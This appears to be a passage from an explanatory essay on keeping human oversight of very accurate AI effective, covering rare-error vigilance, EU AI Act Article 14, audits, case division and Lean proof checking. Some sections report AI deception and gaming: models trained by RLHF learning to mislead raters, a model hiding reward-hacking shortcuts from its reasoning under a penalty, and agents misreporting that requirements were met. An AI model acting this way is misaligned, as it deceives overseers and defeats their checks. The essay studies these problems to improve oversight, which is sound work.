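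The checklist did best on both measures, but each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier to judge. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an outline of sensible steps can hide a step the agent carried out badly.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display that linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgements. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more right answers.

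When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, but the study was too small to rule out chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks on the checklist may have contributed. The researchers made the checklist from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick beside that requirement.

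### Errors and hesitation on purpose

If people check more when an advisor seems fallible, a designer could make it give wrong answers now and then. This is very hard to justify for an accurate advisor. Let p be its natural error rate, g the increase in the share of natural errors that people catch, r the rate of deliberate errors, and m the share of deliberate errors that slip through. The deliberate errors reduce the total number of uncaught errors only if

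r × m < p × g

Suppose an advisor errs 0.5% of the time, and adding deliberate errors raises the share of its real errors that people catch from 30% to 60%. If people also miss 40% of the deliberate errors, they will miss fewer errors in total only if deliberate errors make up less than 0.375% of answers, or fewer than 4 in 1,000. Real and deliberate errors together would still make up less than 1% of answers, so it is doubtful that adding so few could double the share people catch.

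Planted errors avoid this problem if the system withdraws them before anyone acts on them. An airport's fictional bomb never reaches an aircraft, and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test never ran. An employer can therefore plant errors much more often. They still take up the reviewer's time, and may make her suspicious enough to reject some right answers.

Planted errors are also easier to defend as honest if the system withdraws them. Airport screeners know that the system tests them, though not which bags are tests, and they find out moments later. An advisor that errs on purpose and never reveals the error leaves its user with a false belief about the subject of her question, which could lead to a wrong dose or a bad investment.

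Researchers have also tried lying to people about their own performance. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues told participants that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. Participants then found more of the rare targets. In a mammogram task by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about misses made people report too many targets. An employer who gave false feedback would leave staff unable to judge their own skill, and staff who found out might stop believing real feedback.

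Pretended hesitation causes a different problem by hiding real doubt. Suppose an AI is right 99.5% of the time and hesitates on 2% of its answers, which contain four fifths of its errors. A reviewer who checks those answers will find that one in five is wrong. If the AI also pretends to hesitate on another 18%, she has ten times as many answers to check, and only about one in 50 is wrong. Understating confidence by the same amount on every answer would do less damage, but it would probably stop working if users got feedback, since Li and Steyvers' participants soon learned to correct for it.

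### What happens below an error rate of 1%

Researchers have tested almost none of these measures with errors as rare as those of a very good advisor. Threat image projection does operate under such conditions, since real threats appear in far fewer than 1% of airport bags. But the airport data show only that it can measure screeners' performance, not whether it makes them better at finding real threats. In the experiments with bursts and decoys, targets appeared in 1% or 2% of images. The studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled also used target rates of at least 1%.

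Errors or targets were much more common in the other tests. They appeared in 4% of the images in Chen and Howe's comparison group and 20% of the unlabelled blood cells. At least two of every 15 skin-lesion predictions were wrong, as were half of the answers in the last study of agent displays. Ten of the 30 images in the bonus experiment were chosen because people usually outperformed the AI on them. A bonus or display that helps at these rates may fail when a reviewer encounters one error a month, because she may stop looking at the display or decide that the bonus isn't worth the effort.

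Testing a way to keep reviewers alert takes a lot of data when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of errors caught, researchers need about 93 errors in each group. At an error rate of 0.5%, each group would have to review about 18,600 answers. Planting more errors would shorten the study, but it would also make errors more common, which would change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

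Researchers can get around this by planting one error per person and recruiting many people, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. If half of a group that size used a new display or bonus scheme, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% in the share who refused the dangerous command. Researchers should also count how many harmless commands each half refused.

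## Human oversight when mistakes rarely show

Nobody has yet shown how to keep reviewers alert to errors that occur in fewer than one answer in 100. But European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems, including some that seldom make a visible mistake. The people who design that oversight must decide what it can rely on when reviewers hardly ever see an error or couldn't recognise one.

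### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive purposes such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

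The article doesn't require a person to approve every output. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these high-risk duties, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

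Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt that naming it will achieve much. A supplier might just add a warning to the manual, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still have it. The duty to address the bias falls on suppliers, but the employer who uses the system controls the reviewer's workload, training and time. They argue that employers should share the duty, and that measures should count towards meeting it only if they work.

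A court would struggle to tell whether measures against over-reliance had worked. One bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, and for many decisions nobody agrees on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring program whose supplier defines fairness as selecting every group at a rate at least 80% as high as that of the most successful group. If the program picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test. An employer might still consider the result fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the supplier's threshold. Whether a reviewer who accepts the program's list has relied on it too much therefore depends on the standard used.

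The article mentions overreliance but not underreliance. A supplier could comply by making its system express doubts that encourage people to override it, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the people affected would bear some of the harm. In the face-matching experiments, people were already overriding a good system too often.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) criticizes oversight rules for assuming that reviewers have time to examine what they approve. Reviewers without enough time catch a smaller share of the errors.

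Suppose an office reviews 10,000 AI outputs a year, 2% are wrong, and its staff catch half of the errors. They catch 100 and miss 100. The office then adopts a better AI that halves the error rate, but the number of outputs doubles, and the overworked staff catch only a quarter of the errors. Now they catch 50 and miss 150. The office records half as many errors as before, even though 50% more get through.

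Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. In Naito's model, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff gives them 2.6 more years before it exceeds their capacity. Naito calls the model's central constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the model concerns places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit more work. A hospital has more control over its caseload, so its reviewers may be able to keep up.

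### Whether people can stay in the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, goes further in arguing against relying on the person at the screen. Someone who uses an AI agent has her own work to finish, and must also approve the agent's actions, judge whether they are right and foresee their possible consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. Because most steps are harmless, she gets used to approving them. She also gets less practice at the skills she would need to catch a mistake, since the agent does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

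Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work unaided. They also propose that employers plant errors and check whether people spend longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to score well on these checks without reviewing any better.

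The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that users can't adapt. The paper draws on evidence from other fields and reports no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence on agents comes from users' reports of their own flagging attention. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size after years of work with a very reliable agent is unknown.

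Others think that oversight can work if organisations design it properly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the frequency and severity of harm. They distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist might correct individual reports, engineers might watch for a decline in the program's performance over many scans, and a compliance officer might order changes when patients' reports reveal a problem.

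A hospital that tallies an AI program's errors across all its scans doesn't have to rely on one radiologist to notice them. Suppose the hospital scans 20,000 patients a year and the program's error rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. A radiologist who reads 20 scans a day would see an error every five working days on average instead of every ten, and could easily miss the change. Over the year, the errors would rise from 100 to 200, which the tally would show clearly. But someone has to find out the correct diagnoses to make the tally, for example from later scans or operations.

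The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and that catching errors depends on whether they are detectable. They leave open what to do when effective oversight is impossible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several measures that don't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment, such as enforced breaks and later audits.

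### How training can hide errors

Errors may be hard to detect because training has removed the ones that reviewers notice. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and a wrong answer gets a lower rating only if the rater notices the error.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, of which 60 are blatant and 40 subtle. Reviewers notice 90% of the blatant errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 62 in all. If training on their ratings then removes 90% of the blatant errors and none of the subtle ones, 46 errors remain, and reviewers notice about 13 of them. The model has improved, but reviewers now notice 29% of its errors instead of 62%, even though no one intended to conceal anything.

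Training can also raise approval without improving the answers at all. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training on human ratings. They asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, within three to ten minutes each. After training, people judged the model's answers correct more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. People might have caught more errors with more time, but few reviewers at work have unlimited time either.

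Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the same thing could happen with agents at work. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success, tired users' approvals will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which will make careful review less likely. The researchers have not measured this possible feedback loop.

Reviewers can sometimes check a model's reasoning as well as its answer, because many models write out their reasoning first. Developers read this reasoning for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes a set of tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Open mention of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning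 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also cites a finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the shortcuts themselves increased by that much, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end, and those the reasoning didn't mention rose about fourfold, from 112 to 459. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for admissions would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

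In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The run was small and not part of a released model, and the features of a solution that suggest a shortcut are an imperfect measure of whether the model took one. Google cites the case to explain why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy may keep the reasoning useful as evidence, but it can't do the same for final answers, which developers have to reward or penalise to train the model.

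### Judges who know less than the machine

A fully alert reviewer can still fail if she doesn't know enough to judge the answer. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, tested this with people who lacked expertise in the questions and knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first of two studies, 192 people gave probabilities for two possible answers, talked to GPT-4 and then answered again. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which was meant to stop them from looking only for support for one.

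Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a one-point drop in people's accuracy when it was right would cancel a three-point gain when it was wrong.

In the second study, people who read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who have seen an answer may search for material that supports it, and they will find plenty if the answer is mostly accurate, even if it contains one fatal mistake. But everyone in these studies had access to the model's answer and had good reason to defer to a model that was usually right, so the results can't show how much of their deference was bias.

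Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model outperformed both the model alone and people without it. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants in the earlier experiment may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

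Experts can be in the same position. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right. Several of these were initially marked wrong, until a second look showed that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

If a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the answer key, its disagreement with the key is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 6% of problems and the model on 2%, independently of each other. When they disagree and one of them is right, the model is right about three times in four. A grader who trusts the key will mark down a correct answer in most of these cases.

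Rechecking only the answers that graders marked wrong biases the result, because every correction raises the model's score and errors that the model shares with the answer key stay hidden. To measure the model's accuracy fairly, graders would also have to recheck a sample of the answers they marked right. In physics, a second expert can repeat a calculation, but an employer who rejects a job applicant on an AI's advice will usually never learn how well that person would have done the job.

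### Random audits

An organisation can thoroughly check a random sample of answers instead of expecting reviewers to stay constantly alert. If the AI errs once in 1,000 answers, then by the rule of three, an auditor who catches every error she sees needs to check about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If she catches only half of them, she needs to check about 6,000.

Six thousand checks at ten minutes each take 1,000 hours, which is practical for a system that gives a million answers a year. Specialists can do the audit in short sessions, with no other task at the time. They can also check answers later, when events may have revealed the right ones.

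An audit mainly measures errors and does little to stop them. If an AI advisor gets one in 1,000 answers wrong, a million answers will contain about 1,000 errors, and an audit that perfectly checks 3,000 of those answers would find about three. Audits are also slow to detect a change in the error rate. If the rate doubled, the same audit would find about six errors on average, but it would find six or more about 8% of the time even if the rate had not changed.

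Auditors can save effort by concentrating on risky cases. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, and all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the answers, the error rate in that tenth is one in 100. About 300 random checks there give a 95% chance of finding at least one error, compared with about 3,000 checks across all the answers. Auditors still need to sample the other nine tenths now and then, because their idea of where the risk lies may be wrong.

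An auditor checking 3,000 answers for three errors is also likely to miss some, for the same reasons a baggage screener does, so the organisation would have to plant errors to learn how many she catches. She could avoid being influenced by the AI's answers by working out her own first. But if she is wrong 10% of the time, she will disagree with the AI around 300 times, and the AI will be wrong in only about three of those cases. A larger sample also won't reveal a kind of error that nobody can recognise, though it will make the clean result look more convincing.

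### Dividing cases between AI and people

Another arrangement lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with true and false statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

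In the first stage, 1,501 Americans judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's estimate, could look things up, and earned money for accuracy. The researchers compared how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate with how often the AI would have been right alone. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. The best policy was therefore to let people decide when the estimate was between 33% and 69%, and to let the AI decide otherwise.

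In the second stage, new participants tried this policy and several others.

| Who decides | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI always | 73.3% |
| People always, with a rough three-level signal from the AI | 72.5% |
| People always, with the AI's exact estimate | 72.3% |
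| People always, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than using the AI alone or showing people its estimate on every case. Showing people the estimate on the cases left to them made no clear difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from giving each case to whichever of the two was better at it.

People lost accuracy on the confident cases mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing any undue distrust of the AI would have added 0.1 points. By contrast, the radiologists in Agarwal's 2023 study gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. Professionals may know their own limits better than amateurs do.

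Dividing the work this way also helps reviewers stay attentive. Suppose an AI gives 950 answers in which it is 99.5% confident and 50 in which it is 60% confident. If its confidence is accurate, about 20 of the 50 doubtful answers are wrong. A reviewer who sees only those 50 will find errors often and is unlikely to grow complacent. But nobody checks the 950 confident answers, and about five of those are wrong too.

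When an advisor seems flawless, its confident errors matter most. The arrangement depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, so someone has to check it on cases with known answers, and again after each update. Random audits of the confident cases would catch some of the errors. The fact-checking experiment also counted every error as equally bad, but a hospital might want a person to review some confident answers where a mistake could kill a patient.

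People's share of the work shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their first-stage results to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, without testing new participants. With web access, the model alone agreed with the database on 86.4% of statements. The best division of statements between people and the model would send 13.9% to people, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision with the model's estimate in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

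Even these figures probably understate the model's accuracy. When the researchers examined 20 of its supposed errors, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the database. If that holds for the rest, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough idea. The answer key was also a large part of the problem in the physics test.

### Proofs that a computer can check

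In mathematics, a machine can do the checking. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The next day the proof was also in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's core is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps, definitions and axioms by fixed rules. Fatigue, complacency and persuasive writing don't affect its checks. A mathematician can therefore rely on the result without trusting the AI that produced the proof or understanding every step.

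She still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean's conventions can differ from ordinary usage, so a formula that looks familiar may mean something else. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. A definition can also be so restrictive by mistake that nothing satisfies it, which makes any claim about "all" such objects trivially true.

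This leaves people with a much smaller task. The statement and the definitions it relies on are usually far shorter than the proof, and a reader can study them slowly, once, with colleagues. She also needs to confirm that the proof adds no unusual axioms. She has to know the subject well, but she doesn't have to stay alert for a rare mistake in a long stream of correct work.

Most advice can't be checked this way, because no formal statement captures what makes a diagnosis or a hiring decision right. Parts of it can sometimes be checked, though. For example, a hospital could prove that its dosing program follows a published formula for every weight and age. If the formula came from trials on adults, the program could still recommend a harmful dose for a child, even though the proof was valid. Someone who knows how children respond to the drug would have to notice that the hospital had chosen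 the wrong formula.
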